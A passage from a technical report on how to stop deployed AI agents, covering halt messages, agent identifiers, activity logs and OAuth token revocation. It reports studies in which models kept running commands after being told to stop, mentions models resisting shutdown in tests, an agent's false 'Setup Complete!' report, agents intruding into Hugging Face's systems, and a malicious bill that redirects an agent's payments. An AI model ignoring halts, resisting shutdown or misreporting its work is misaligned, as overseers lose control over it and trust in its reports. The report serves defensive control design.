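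The 16 percent figure makes the broad controls look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts redone work as lost. After a late alarm, returning to a checkpoint in LangGraph made the run only about 7 percent longer than the comparison run. Many companies would accept that delay to be sure of containing a fault. The greater risk in going back is that the agents repeat actions that have already taken effect outside the workflow.

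### Asking the model to stop

The functions described so far act on the software around the model. A halt message is a written request for the model itself to stop, and it works only if the model complies. It may be the only option for someone who doesn't control the agent program, such as the owner of a server that is receiving commands from another company's agent. The agent appears on the server as the person whose credential it is using.

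*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard message for this situation and tests whether models obey it. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask automated visitors to leave certain pages alone. Munirathinam cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of deployed agents, as finding that only 6 of 30 have a stated commitment to respect robots.txt.

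In the first mid-task experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check the health of a server by running commands on it and then write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received an instruction to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. In half of the trials, the instruction appeared at the end of the command's output, where a server's owner could put it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation.

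Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials. On average, the agents ran about two and a half more commands, which was roughly the rest of the task. The channel affected only whether they mentioned the halt, which they always did when it was in the conversation and never did when it was in the command output. In the conversation trials, the agents typically finished the work and then noted that somebody had asked them to stop.

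Munirathinam repeated the command-output version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 trials. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. When the server displayed a notice at login prohibiting automated access, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini in 11 of 20. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that respects access notices will also obey a halt partway through a task.

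OpenAI released both models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in 2024, about two years before the study. A further experiment on a simulated task tested six models, including newer ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 trials, but none of the other five stopped in more than 5 of 20. These results show that newer models are not necessarily more obedient, but they do not show how often today's best models would stop, because none of the six is among the leading models of late 2026.

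### Why the stop should not depend on the model

In the same simulated task, Munirathinam also moved the decision to stop from the model to the agent program. The program searched every tool result for a halt message and, if it found one, ended the loop before the model could read it. This stopped the agent in 120 of 120 trials, compared with 28 of 120 when the model had to decide. The program never stopped an agent by mistake in the 60 trials without a halt message. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, since the program ends the loop without any decision by the model.

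A stop that relies on the model would also be hard to test in advance. Compliance differed widely between models, and some have resisted shutdown in tests. An agent program may switch to a backup model in the middle of a task, so the model that receives the stop instruction may not be the one the deployer tested. If a model does obey stop instructions, anyone who can write text that it reads may be able to send it a forged one.

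Joshi's test shows a gap in Munirathinam's method. The program looks for the halt message in tool results, so it cannot act until a tool returns. A 30-second command that is already running finishes first. A complete stop function therefore has to end the running tool as well as the loop, and the person stopping the agent has to control the program that the function acts on. The owner of the server in Munirathinam's example does not control that program, and can only ask the agent to leave or refuse its commands.

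A halt message is still useful as a first request because it lets a cooperative model report what it has done and what it has left unfinished, which a killed process can't do. The deployer can allow a few seconds for that report and then end the loop and the running tools, regardless of the reply.

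## Agent identifiers and activity logs

Stopping a particular agent requires knowing which one it is. An operator who finds a suspicious payment has to work out which running copy of an agent requested it, who is responsible for that copy, and what else it has started. A company with one agent can usually find this out by asking around, but a bank can't do that when it receives requests from thousands of agents, nearly all of which belong to other people.

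An agent identifier is a verifiable name for one running copy of an agent, linked to the person or organization responsible for it. An activity log is a record of what that copy has done. The identifier helps an operator stop the right copy, and the log helps them find the tokens, jobs and requests that would otherwise remain after it stops.

### An intrusion from an unknown source

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the attack by OpenAI's agents. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, removed the attacker's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the affected credentials. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. The model could have been a hosted commercial one or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

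Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, as Perez recounts. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July. Its security team had noticed unusual activity internally, and Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies' teams made contact.

A target can defend itself without knowing the source, because it controls its own servers and credentials. But Hugging Face could not have asked anyone to stop the agents themselves. A hosted model would have had a provider to contact, but an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines would not. Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out the timeline and which credentials the agents had touched. The log covered only Hugging Face's own systems, so the company could not tell from it who had set the agents to work or what they were doing elsewhere.

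Agent identifiers probably would not have solved this case, since an agent that breaks into a system has no reason to identify itself there. They are more useful when an agent uses a service openly, with its deployer's permission, and then does something wrong, as the invoice agent did.

### Why addresses and tokens are not enough

Services already distinguish visitors by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Chan and colleagues point out that these addresses can change and that several users can share one. The invoice agent, its nightly script and the whole accounts department may all connect to the bank from the same address. If the bank blocks that address, it also cuts off the accountants, and the agent can return from a server with a different address.

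A token gives more information than an address because it shows which account the agent is using and with what permissions. But each token is meaningful only to the service that accepts it, so if an agent uses one token at the bank and another at the mail provider, neither can tell that the same agent holds both. Chan and colleagues add that such tokens do not link a sub-agent to the agent that created it, and do not cover dealings between agents. If three agents at the invoice company share one bank key, the bank can't refuse one of them without refusing all three.

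### Identifiers, legal identities and certificates

Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent instance a unique identifier that works across services. An investigator could use it to recognise the same agent at a bank and a mail provider, and to connect the actions of sub-agents to the agent that started them. A service could use it to block one instance without blocking the others.

The identifier also has to be traceable to a person or organisation. Chan and colleagues use the term *identity binding* for confirming the identity of a person or organisation and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. The record may need several names, such as the employee who uses the agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. It should also include somebody who can stop the agent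 immediately, because the person who is legally responsible may have no access to the agent program.

Certificates could add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. A bank might accept payment requests only from agents whose certificate states that a person reviews every payment. Someone must be able to revoke a certificate when its claims stop being true, and Chan and colleagues leave open when a certificate should be revoked. Switching the agent to a backup model seems a clear reason to revoke it, since tests of one model's behaviour don't carry over to another.

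The value of a certificate depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study they cite found that certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A service deciding which agent to stop should therefore put more weight on facts it can verify itself, such as which key signed a request.

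### Separate channels for agents

A service may have to act before it knows which agent is at fault. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which separate agent traffic from other traffic. A channel could be a special interface for agents, a reserved block of IP addresses or a separate routing system. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, a service could close the agent channel and leave its website open to people.

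If the bank closed its agent channel at 10:05, the invoice agent could not make new payment requests through it, but the accountants could still pay bills by hand. The bank could do this without the agent's identifier or the company's cooperation, but it would also shut out every other customer's agent.

The method works only on agents that use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest encouraging agents to use it by offering simpler interfaces and higher request limits. Agents have less reason to use such channels as they get better at using websites built for people, so the time for introducing them may be short. A service can also look for behaviour that suggests an agent, such as clicking faster than a person could, but common tests for telling people from machines are unreliable.

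Agents also write ordinary software. The nightly script at the invoice company may use the same banking interface as any accounting program. If so, it could still make payments after the bank closed the agent channel.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) describes a detailed identifier scheme. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Singla, an independent author, wrote it alone, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The first version was posted in April 2026, and the June revision expires on 12 December 2026.

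An agent receives its identifier as follows:

1. The deployer generates a pair of cryptographic keys for the agent. The agent uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures.
2. Software computes the identifier from the public key. It applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a fixed-length number called a hash, and keeps the first 128 of its 256 bits. The result has the form `did:aip:personal:9f3a1c82b4e6d7f0a2b5c8e1d4f7a0b3`, in which "personal" is the type of agent.
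3. The principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose authority the agent will act, sees a consent screen. It shows the agent's model, purpose, deployer and permissions, and how long the approval will last, which can be from five minutes to a year. The principal approves by signing.
4. The deployer sends the identity record, the list of permissions and the signed approval to a registry, a database that services can consult. The registry runs a fixed series of checks and rejects the whole registration if a required one fails.

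The identifier comes from the key, so an impostor with a different key can't claim it. The identity record also contains the agent's name, model, model provider, and creation date. It lists only one model, so it would be out of date after the invoice agent switched to its second provider. Permissions can be narrow, such as reading email without sending it, or making payments up to a daily total.

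Every chain of approvals must start with a person or an organisation (the principal), not an agent. This does not amount to identity binding as Chan and colleagues define it, because the principal's own identifier may prove only that someone controls a key or a web domain. Singla requires evidence of how the principal authenticated only for the highest-risk operations, but a registry can require it for other operations too.

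When the agent uses a service, the service verifies it:

1. The agent presents a short-lived token, signed with its private key, that names the agent, the service and the permissions it wants to use.
2. The service rejects an expired token. Otherwise it fetches the agent's public key from the registry and checks the signature.
3. It checks that the token is meant for this service and that nobody has already used it.
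4. It checks whether anyone has revoked the agent.
5. It follows the signed approvals back to the principal and compares the request with the registered permissions.
6. For sensitive operations, the agent must also sign the particular request, so a thief who has the token but not the private key can't use it.

These checks establish who the agent is and what it may do, but not whether its request is sensible. If an attacker uses a malicious bill to trick the invoice agent into paying the wrong account, the agent still passes every check. Singla treats such tricks as outside the protocol's scope and aims only to limit how long an attacker can benefit before somebody revokes the agent.

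To revoke an agent, the principal sends the registry a signed order. A full revocation is permanent, and narrower orders withdraw particular permissions or the authority the agent has passed on. Another agent may give the order if it is above the target in the chain of approvals. The registry can also revoke an agent without an order, for example when the agent stops sending a regular signal that it is still running.

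The bank may not revoke the invoice agent's identifier. It can refuse the agent's requests, but the identifier stays valid everywhere else until the company acts. This restriction prevents a competitor from shutting down a company's agents with a false complaint, but a service that notices the harm first still has to reach the principal.

A valid revocation makes only the services that use the protocol refuse the agent, and does not stop the agent program itself. For low-risk operations, these services may rely on a list of revocations that is up to 15 minutes old. For sensitive operations, they must check the registry every time.

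It is too early to know whether services will adopt this design. Another IETF draft has the same name but a different design. There, the agent signs every outgoing action, and a proxy between the agent and its tools allows, denies or holds each one. A deployer could use that proxy to stop the agent without waiting for each service to check a registry.

### Copies, forks and restarts

Singla's scheme assigns an identifier to a key rather than to a running copy of an agent. If somebody starts a second copy of the invoice agent with the same private key, both copies have the same identifier. The registry doesn't accept the same key twice, but the operator doesn't have to register the second copy. Services can't tell the copies apart, so a revocation stops both, even if one was working properly.

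Each copy of an agent needs its own key to be identifiable as an instance in Chan and colleagues' sense. Singla recommends storing private keys in protected hardware or a similar key store, which makes them harder to copy to another machine. However, a service cannot check that a deployer has done so. For short tasks, the draft has an "ephemeral" agent type, whose registration must name the task and expires automatically.

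A restart is different, because the new copy continues the same work. A hosted service may replace a crashed program and resume from the session's log. If the replacement had a new identifier with no link to the old one, a stop order issued under the old identifier would not apply to it. The replacement should keep the old identifier and any stop order against it.

A fork happens when somebody copies an agent's history and lets both versions continue separately. Each version keeps that whole history, including any malicious instruction from a supplier's bill. Each should have its own identifier and a record of where it split, so that somebody who stops one knows to check the other. Singla's registry records each sub-agent's parent, but a copy an operator makes by hand would not appear there.

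### Privacy and pseudonymous identifiers

If every agent had to carry its user's name, services could track people's activities in much more detail. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked records to identify agents worth attacking and plant malicious instructions on the websites those agents visit.

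Identity binding can keep the responsible person's name private. A service could see only a pseudonymous identifier and proof that a real person is responsible, while a trusted intermediary holds the name. The intermediary would disclose it only under set conditions, much as internet providers disclose customers' identities in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also forward a stop request to the deployer without disclosing the name.

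Pseudonyms still require a choice between privacy and speed. If an agent uses the same pseudonym everywhere, services can combine their records and perhaps work out who the user is. If it uses a different one at each service, only the intermediary can tell that the agent causing trouble at the bank is also sending the emails. Stopping the agent across several services then has to wait for the intermediary, which would need staff or software ready to respond at any hour.

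Singla's draft allows more anonymity for low-risk operations, where the principal's identifier can be a bare cryptographic key. Sensitive operations require an identifier based on a web domain. Some division like this seems right, because a bank has good reason to demand an accountable name before an agent moves money, while an agent reading a public web page can stay anonymous at little risk to anyone.

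### Stolen identifiers and agents that carry none

A thief who copies an agent's private key can act under the agent's name, and the company that deployed the agent may be blamed for what the thief does. If the deployer can't replace the key, it has to revoke the identifier, which stops its own agent as well as the thief's. Singla's draft lets the deployer keep the identifier by naming a fallback key at registration, storing it offline, and using it once to replace a stolen key. But anyone who steals the fallback key can take permanent control of the identifier, so if both keys may have been stolen, the deployer has to revoke the identifier and register a new one.

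Logs help to distinguish an agent's requests from those of someone who has stolen its identifier. If a bank's log contains a payment request under the agent's identifier and the log of the company running the agent does not, the request probably came from somebody else. This comparison fails if the attacker has taken over the agent program, because the company's log then contains the attacker's requests too.

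Criminals will not register their agents, and many careless deployers won't either. A service that deals only with agents can require an identifier, but this is harder for a service that also deals with ordinary programs, which have no agent identifiers and can't always be told apart from agents. Such a service can still limit what unidentified visitors may do, for instance by letting them read prices but not place orders. Identifiers are therefore most useful for stopping agents whose deployers want to be able to stop them. Against other agents, a service has to rely on its own defences, as Hugging Face did.

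### What the log has to record

A log used for stopping an agent has to show everything the agent has obtained or started that could still have an effect. Many logs are designed instead to explain a failure afterwards.

| What the agent did | What to record | What closes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained a credential | Its reference number, service, permissions and expiry time | Expiry or revocation |
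| Started a sub-agent | Its identifier, task and credentials | Its end, with nothing of its own still open |
| Scheduled a job | The machine, the schedule and the credential that the job uses | Deletion, or the last run of a job with an end date |
| Sent a request | The service, the time and the service's reference number | Completion, refusal or cancellation |

The log should never contain credentials, because anyone who read it could use them. Singla applies the same rule to records about stolen keys, which may list a token's number, permissions and times but not the token itself. The log also doesn't need the text of prompts or emails. Leaving these out answers part of the privacy objection, although a list of payments and their times can still reveal a lot about a business.

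The software should record each request before sending it and add the outcome when the service replies. If the program crashes in between, the log contains a request without an outcome, and the operator knows to check with the service whether the request went through. If the software wrote the entry only after the reply, a crash before that point could leave, for example, a payment with no record in the log.

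### The log for the invoice agent

Suppose that the invoice company had kept such a log. One minute after somebody shut off the first model endpoint, it might have contained these entries:

| Time | What the agent or its program did | State at 10:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine days earlier, 16:20 | Scheduled job J-1, which pays approved invoices at 02:00 each night with bank key K-3 | Active |
| 09:50:00 | Obtained access token T-81, valid until 10:50, and refresh token R-12 | Both valid |
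| 09:58:12 | Started sub-agent S-1 with token T-82 | Running |
| 10:02:40 | Requested check C-17 from the purchasing department's supplier-checking agent | No answer yet |
| 10:03:55 | Handed emails M-1 to M-40 to the mail server | Queued |
| 10:04:58 | Requested payment P-204 from the bank | Accepted, not settled |
| 10:05:01 | Marked invoices 311 and 312 as approved | Done |
| 10:05:02 | Changed a supplier's bank details, after saving the old ones | Done |
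| 10:05:04 | Switched to the model at the second provider | Running |

An operator can turn this into a list of orders. Orders about P-204 and K-3 have to go to the bank, those about the forty emails to the mail server, and those about T-81, T-82 and R-12 to whoever issued the tokens. The company itself has to stop the program and the sub-agent and delete J-1. It should withdraw check C-17 but leave the supplier-checking agent running for the purchasing department.

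The finished entries also show which invoices J-1 would pay next, and the saved bank details let the company correct the supplier's record.

The entry for J-1 is the hardest to obtain. An ordinary log of tool calls might show only that the agent had saved a file and run a command, and an operator in a hurry would not realize that it had scheduled a nightly payment. The agent's own account is not reliable enough to use instead, as the "Setup Complete!" message in the study by Shapira and colleagues showed. A deployer can have the operating system's scheduler write the entry, or forbid the agent to use the scheduler directly and give it a scheduling tool that writes the entry. The log also has to keep each entry for as long as it stays open. A system that deleted everything after a week would have deleted J-1 two days earlier.

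An agent has not fully stopped if its activity log still has an open entry. It may still be active even when no entries are open, because the log may have missed some of its activity.

### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who wants to hide a mistake, or an agent with access to the file, may alter the log. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable but does not prevent them. Singla's draft includes one for agreements under which organisations work together through agents. This log records events such as adding an agent or approving a step, not individual tool calls. Each entry has a sequence number and the signature of whoever made the change it records, and the registry must refuse any request to edit or delete an entry. Altering an entry would invalidate its signature, and removing one from the middle would leave a gap in the numbers.

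Removing the newest entries would leave no gap. The registry stores the latest sequence number separately, but a dishonest registry operator could change that too. A common remedy is a hash chain, in which the hash for each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the text of entry *n*, *hₙ* is its hash and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. A change to any entry changes every later hash. If the invoice company sends the newest hash to an outside auditor every minute, the auditor can detect whether the company later rewrites or drops anything that the hash covers. The auditor needs to see only the hashes.

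Signatures and hashes don't guarantee that a log entry is true. Joshi's agent program recorded a command as aborted while the command was still running, and a hash chain would have preserved that false entry. Where possible, the log should therefore record the outcome reported by the system that carried out the action, such as a bank's confirmation that it has cancelled a payment.

### Who should keep the log

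The deployer is best placed to keep the full log, because no other party can see the tokens, sub-agents and scheduled jobs together. The model provider sees the tool calls its model requests, but not what a script does afterwards. The bank sees only the requests that reach it. Each should keep its own records under the agent's identifier, so that an investigator can match a request in one log with its outcome in another.

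The deployer should keep the log on a different machine from the agent program, so that stopping the program or cutting its power does not destroy the log. The agent should not be able to edit the log. An intermediary that attaches credentials to outgoing requests, as in Anthropic's hosted service, is a good place to write the entries, because the agent can't use those credentials without going through it. The intermediary does not record anything the agent does with a credential from elsewhere.

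Investigators also need to be able to analyse the log quickly. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the 17,000 events in its log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model for log analysis before they need it.

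## Revoking an agent's credentials and permissions

Once an operator knows which tokens and keys an agent holds, the next step is to revoke them. This works even if nobody can reach the agent program, because the services the agent uses enforce the revocation. The program may keep running and the model may keep making decisions, but a bank, for example, will reject the agent's payment requests.

The main weakness of revocation is delay. Many services accept a token without checking whether it has been revoked, so the agent can keep using it after the order to revoke it. The revocation delay, which is the time from that order until every service has stopped accepting the credential, can exceed an hour with ordinary settings. An agent can make thousands of requests in that time, far more than an office worker would.

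### How delegated access works under OAuth

The common standard for delegated access is OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. For the invented invoice agent, it would work like this:

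1. The agent program sends an employee to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The employee logs in and sees which permissions the program wants, such as reading bills and requesting payments. OAuth calls such a permission a scope.
2. If the employee consents, the server records the approval, called a grant, and gives the program an access token and a refresh token.
3. The program attaches the access token to every request. The service that receives the request checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action.
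4. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token. The employee does not have to be there.

South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user was offline. That suits an agent that works overnight, but it also means the agent doesn't stop just because the user logs off.

### Giving the agent its own credentials

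If an agent uses an employee's own login, services can't tell the two apart, and anyone who blocks the agent also locks out the employee. South and colleagues propose an extension of OAuth and of OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, that uses three separate tokens:

- The **user's ID token** is the ordinary proof of who the user is, signed by the login service.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
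- The **delegation token**, which the user signs, authorises this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two tokens and states the agent's permissions and the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time or an address that handles revocation.

Before granting access, a service checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a properly registered agent. The user can stop the agent by revoking this token, without logging out. The proposed design has not been tested, and it helps only at services that accept the new tokens. If a token had an expiry time but no means of revocation, the user also could not withdraw it before it expired.

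South and colleagues recommend writing permissions as rules that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of folders that the agent may read. A language model can translate a user's plain-English instructions into such rules, which the user reviews. Rules of this kind make a permission easier to withdraw, because the change takes effect regardless of what the model does.

Microsoft gives agents separate identities in Entra ID, its service for managing logins and permissions. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an administrator can disable a single agent, disable the blueprint behind a group of agents, or block every agent identity in the organisation. A disabled agent can no longer log in or receive new tokens, but its record remains for investigators.

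The organisation-wide block may fail to stop an agent for two reasons. First, Microsoft recommends trying it in "report-only" mode, which shows the block's effect without enforcing it. A company that hasn't finished this trial before an emergency may switch on a block that stops nothing. Second, the block misses some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools, because those agents have ordinary application identities. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may encourage teams to build new agents with application identities too, which makes them harder to distinguish from other software.

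### Waiting for a token to expire

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to stop renewing its access tokens. A token with an expiry time stops working when it expires, even if the authorization server is down and nobody has noticed the problem.

An access token usually takes about an hour to expire. By default, Microsoft gives each token a random lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes. Tokens from the built-in authorization server at Okta, another large identity provider, last 60 minutes, and customers cannot change this. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that even after an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token that an attacker already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

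The invoice company also has to revoke the refresh token. If it leaves that token valid and waits for the agent's access token to expire at 10:50, the program uses the refresh token to get another access token and continues the task.

Shorter token lifetimes make every program depend more heavily on the authorization server. Microsoft tried them and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

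### Revoking a token at its issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token early. The program sends the token to a revocation address at the authorization server, which checks that the token belongs to that program and then invalidates it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

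It is best to revoke the refresh token first, because otherwise the agent program can use it to obtain a new access token while the operator is still cancelling the old one. When a server cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens issued under the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. A server that revokes an access token does not have to cancel the refresh token, so the refresh token may still work.

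Whether the agent's access ends at once depends on the kind of access token:

- A **self-contained token** carries its own permissions and expiry time, usually with the issuer's signature. A service can check it without contacting the issuer, so it may not learn of the revocation.
- A **reference token** is a string that points to a record at the issuer. The service has to ask the issuer what it means, and discovers the revocation when it asks.

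The standard revocation request comes from the program that holds the token, which may be the program the operator is trying to stop. To send the request themselves, the operator needs a copy of the token and the program's login details. Otherwise, the account owner can withdraw the grant, or the authorization server can revoke tokens without a request. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would also let an outside security tool request the revocation of all of a user's tokens. This is useful when nobody knows which tokens an attacker has, but if the agent shares its user's account, the user also has to log in again.

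The server's reply can also be misleading, because the server reports success both when it has revoked a token and when the token it received was already invalid. If a script sends a garbled copy of the token, it gets a success reply while the real token still works. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable (code 503), then under the standard, the program should assume that the token still exists and try again later.

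### Checking a token's status at each use

A service can check whether each token it receives is still active by sending it to the authorization server, as *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes. For an active token, the server's reply can also include the scope, the user and the expiry time. For an inactive one, the server should give no further details, so the service doesn't learn whether the token expired or was revoked.

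If the bank checks with the authorization server before every payment that the token is still valid, the revocation delay falls almost to zero, even for self-contained tokens. However, each request then requires an extra network exchange, and the bank depends on the authorization server's speed and availability.

Many services would rather save the answer and reuse it for a while. Richer permits this until the token's expiry time, but warns that a revoked token will still work while the saved answer is in use. A service that saves answers for five minutes makes far fewer checks, but a revoked token may keep working there for up to five minutes. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services save no answers.

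Deciding whether to allow an agent's tool call can take very little time. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small program that authorises each of an agent's tool calls and includes a revocation check. It took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop, excluding network time. A company that runs such a checkpoint close to its agents can therefore check far more often than one that has to contact a distant server.

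### Pushing revocations to services

The authorization server can instead notify services when a revocation happens. Between revocations, services can decide on requests without contacting the server. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved three specifications for sharing security events in real time. They include the Shared Signals Framework, which delivers the events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines messages about changes to a login session.

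Final specifications don't guarantee that two companies' products work together. The OpenID Foundation also has a CAEP interoperability profile, but its *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) announced in September that the profile needed changes and would be reviewed again.

Microsoft uses a system based on CAEP for Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. When an administrator disables an account, changes its password or revokes its refresh tokens, Entra ID sends an event to these services, which then reject the account's existing tokens. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

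Changes to permissions can take much longer. If an administrator removes an account from a group or edits an access policy, the change may take up to a day to reach these services. Microsoft has cut the delay for some policy updates to two hours, and it tells administrators to also revoke the user's session in urgent cases. Removing an agent from the group that may read financial records is therefore a poor way to stop it in an emergency.

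Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours when both the program and the service support pushed revocation. Microsoft says this improves resilience, since programs can keep working through an Entra ID outage. But a service that misses a revocation event may accept a revoked token for more than a day. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also warns that the longer lifetimes are not necessarily an improvement.

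Coverage is much narrower for software with its own identity, which is how many agents run. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's general interface to its online services, are covered. The developer has to opt in, and "managed identities", whose credentials Microsoft looks after, are excluded.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes how an administrator can cut off a suspect application. Marking the application's identity as compromised makes Entra ID push a revocation, provided that the application's tokens contain the marker showing support for such revocations. A separate policy then has to stop anyone from signing in to the application again. Both steps are also needed for an agent, because if its program holds its own password or secret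 key, it can log in again and get a new token.

If an administrator disables a user's account because of a false alarm and then re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise that the account is active again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

### Leases that lapse unless renewed

All of these methods except expiry require someone to give an order and a message to get through. A lease is a short permission that expires unless the authority renews it, so the agent stops if a message is lost or the operator is absent.

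An access token with a refresh token is already a kind of lease, since the authorization server can refuse each renewal. With a five-minute lease, the agent loses access at most five minutes after the operator forbids renewal. But it has to renew 288 times a day, compared with 24 for a one-hour lease, and if the authorization server is down for more than five minutes, every agent that relies on it stops. Microsoft's experience with short token lifetimes suggests that these are real drawbacks.

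A lease protects against unnoticed problems only if a person or another program must approve its renewal. If the server automatically renews the lease whenever the agent requests it, a faulty agent can keep its access indefinitely. The invoice company could require its monitoring software to approve each renewal, or have an employee confirm once a day that the nightly payments should continue.

### How many late requests get through

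A simple formula gives the greatest number of requests that a service can accept after the order to revoke a token:

*N ≤ r × min(T, d + c)*

Here *r* is the agent's request rate, *T* is the token's remaining life, *d* is the time the revocation takes to register, and *c* is the longest gap between status checks. In the worst case, the service checks the token just before the revocation registers and doesn't check again until *c* has passed, so it may accept the token until *d + c* after the order. The token expires after *T*, so the bound on the number of requests accepted after the order is *r* times the shorter of *T* and *d + c*.

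Suppose the invoice company revokes the agent's access token at 10:06, the revocation registers almost at once, and the agent makes one request a second. The token expires at 10:50, so *T* is 44 minutes, or 2,640 seconds.

| How the service treats the token | Longest delay | Late requests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the expiry time | 44 minutes | 2,640 |
| Receives a pushed revocation after 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 900 |
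| Checks the status every five minutes | 5 minutes | 300 |
| Checks the status at every request | Almost none | Almost none |

If the token had a 28-hour lifetime instead and the pushed event never arrived, the service could accept 99,840 late requests.

These are upper limits. With checks every five minutes, about 150 requests get through on average if the order arrives at a random moment. The number grows in proportion to the agent's speed, so an agent that makes 100 requests a second could get 30,000 through in the same five minutes.

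The bound applies to each service separately, so if the agent uses the same token at several services, the company has to add up the results. The slowest service determines the revocation delay. The formula does not count requests that a service accepted before the order, such as the payment from 10:04:58.

### Limiting the number of uses

A credential can also expire after a set number of uses. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, proposed such credentials, and *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) analysed them. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, compares a token to a processor's cached copy of data, which can go out of date when the original changes. If a credential allows *n* operations before the agent has to ask for a new one, the agent can perform at most *n* operations with it after a revocation,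 however fast it works.

Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation and counted the operations that agents carried out after losing authorization. The simulation measures time in "ticks", which have no fixed length in seconds. In the first scenario, one agent updates sales records at 100 operations per tick. In the second, a payment agent is compromised and the authority must revoke access along a delegation chain of ten slow agents. In the third, an agent suddenly speeds up to 12 operations per tick, and monitoring software detects this and revokes its access. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

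| Scenario | Pushed revocation | Check at intervals | Expiry only | Limited uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sales agent | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Banking agents | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Sudden burst | 108 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16 |

The use limit did best in the first scenario, with 120 times fewer unauthorised operations than expiry alone. But the comparison is uneven because the agent uses up its 50 operations in half a tick, while the expiring credential lasts 60 ticks. A credential that expired after half a tick would also have let through 50 operations. The use limit has an advantage when the agent's speed changes. If the agent became ten times faster, the half-tick credential would allow 500 operations, while the use limit would still allow 50.

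With slow agents, the advantage disappeared. The use limit did slightly worse than expiry in the banking scenario, partly because the expiring credentials had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came. In the burst scenario, the expiring credentials were valid for 3,000 ticks in a simulation that lasted 300, so they never expired. The 184-fold improvement Parakhin reports there depends heavily on that choice. Checking at intervals beat pushed revocation in the same scenario because the agent's next check happened to come soon, while the push took ten ticks to spread.

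With a limit of 50 uses per credential, one operation in 50 requires a renewal, which Parakhin counts as 2 percent overhead. With a limit of ten uses, the overhead is 10 percent.

The simulation used at most ten agents and no language models or real services. In the first scenario, the agent works at a constant speed, so the results match Parakhin's formulas exactly. This confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how real networks behave. Parakhin's program also keeps the count with the agent. A compromised agent could ignore it, so in practice the services or a gateway would have to do the counting. If several services accepted the same credential without sharing a count, each might allow the full number of uses.

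Parakhin acknowledges that a use limit restricts how many operations an agent performs, not how harmful they are. A compromised agent could use its last 50 operations for the 50 most harmful actions available. The invoice agent can do more damage with one large payment than with 49 look-ups, so a limit on the total amount it can pay would protect the company better. Revocation also does not remove the information the agent has already read.

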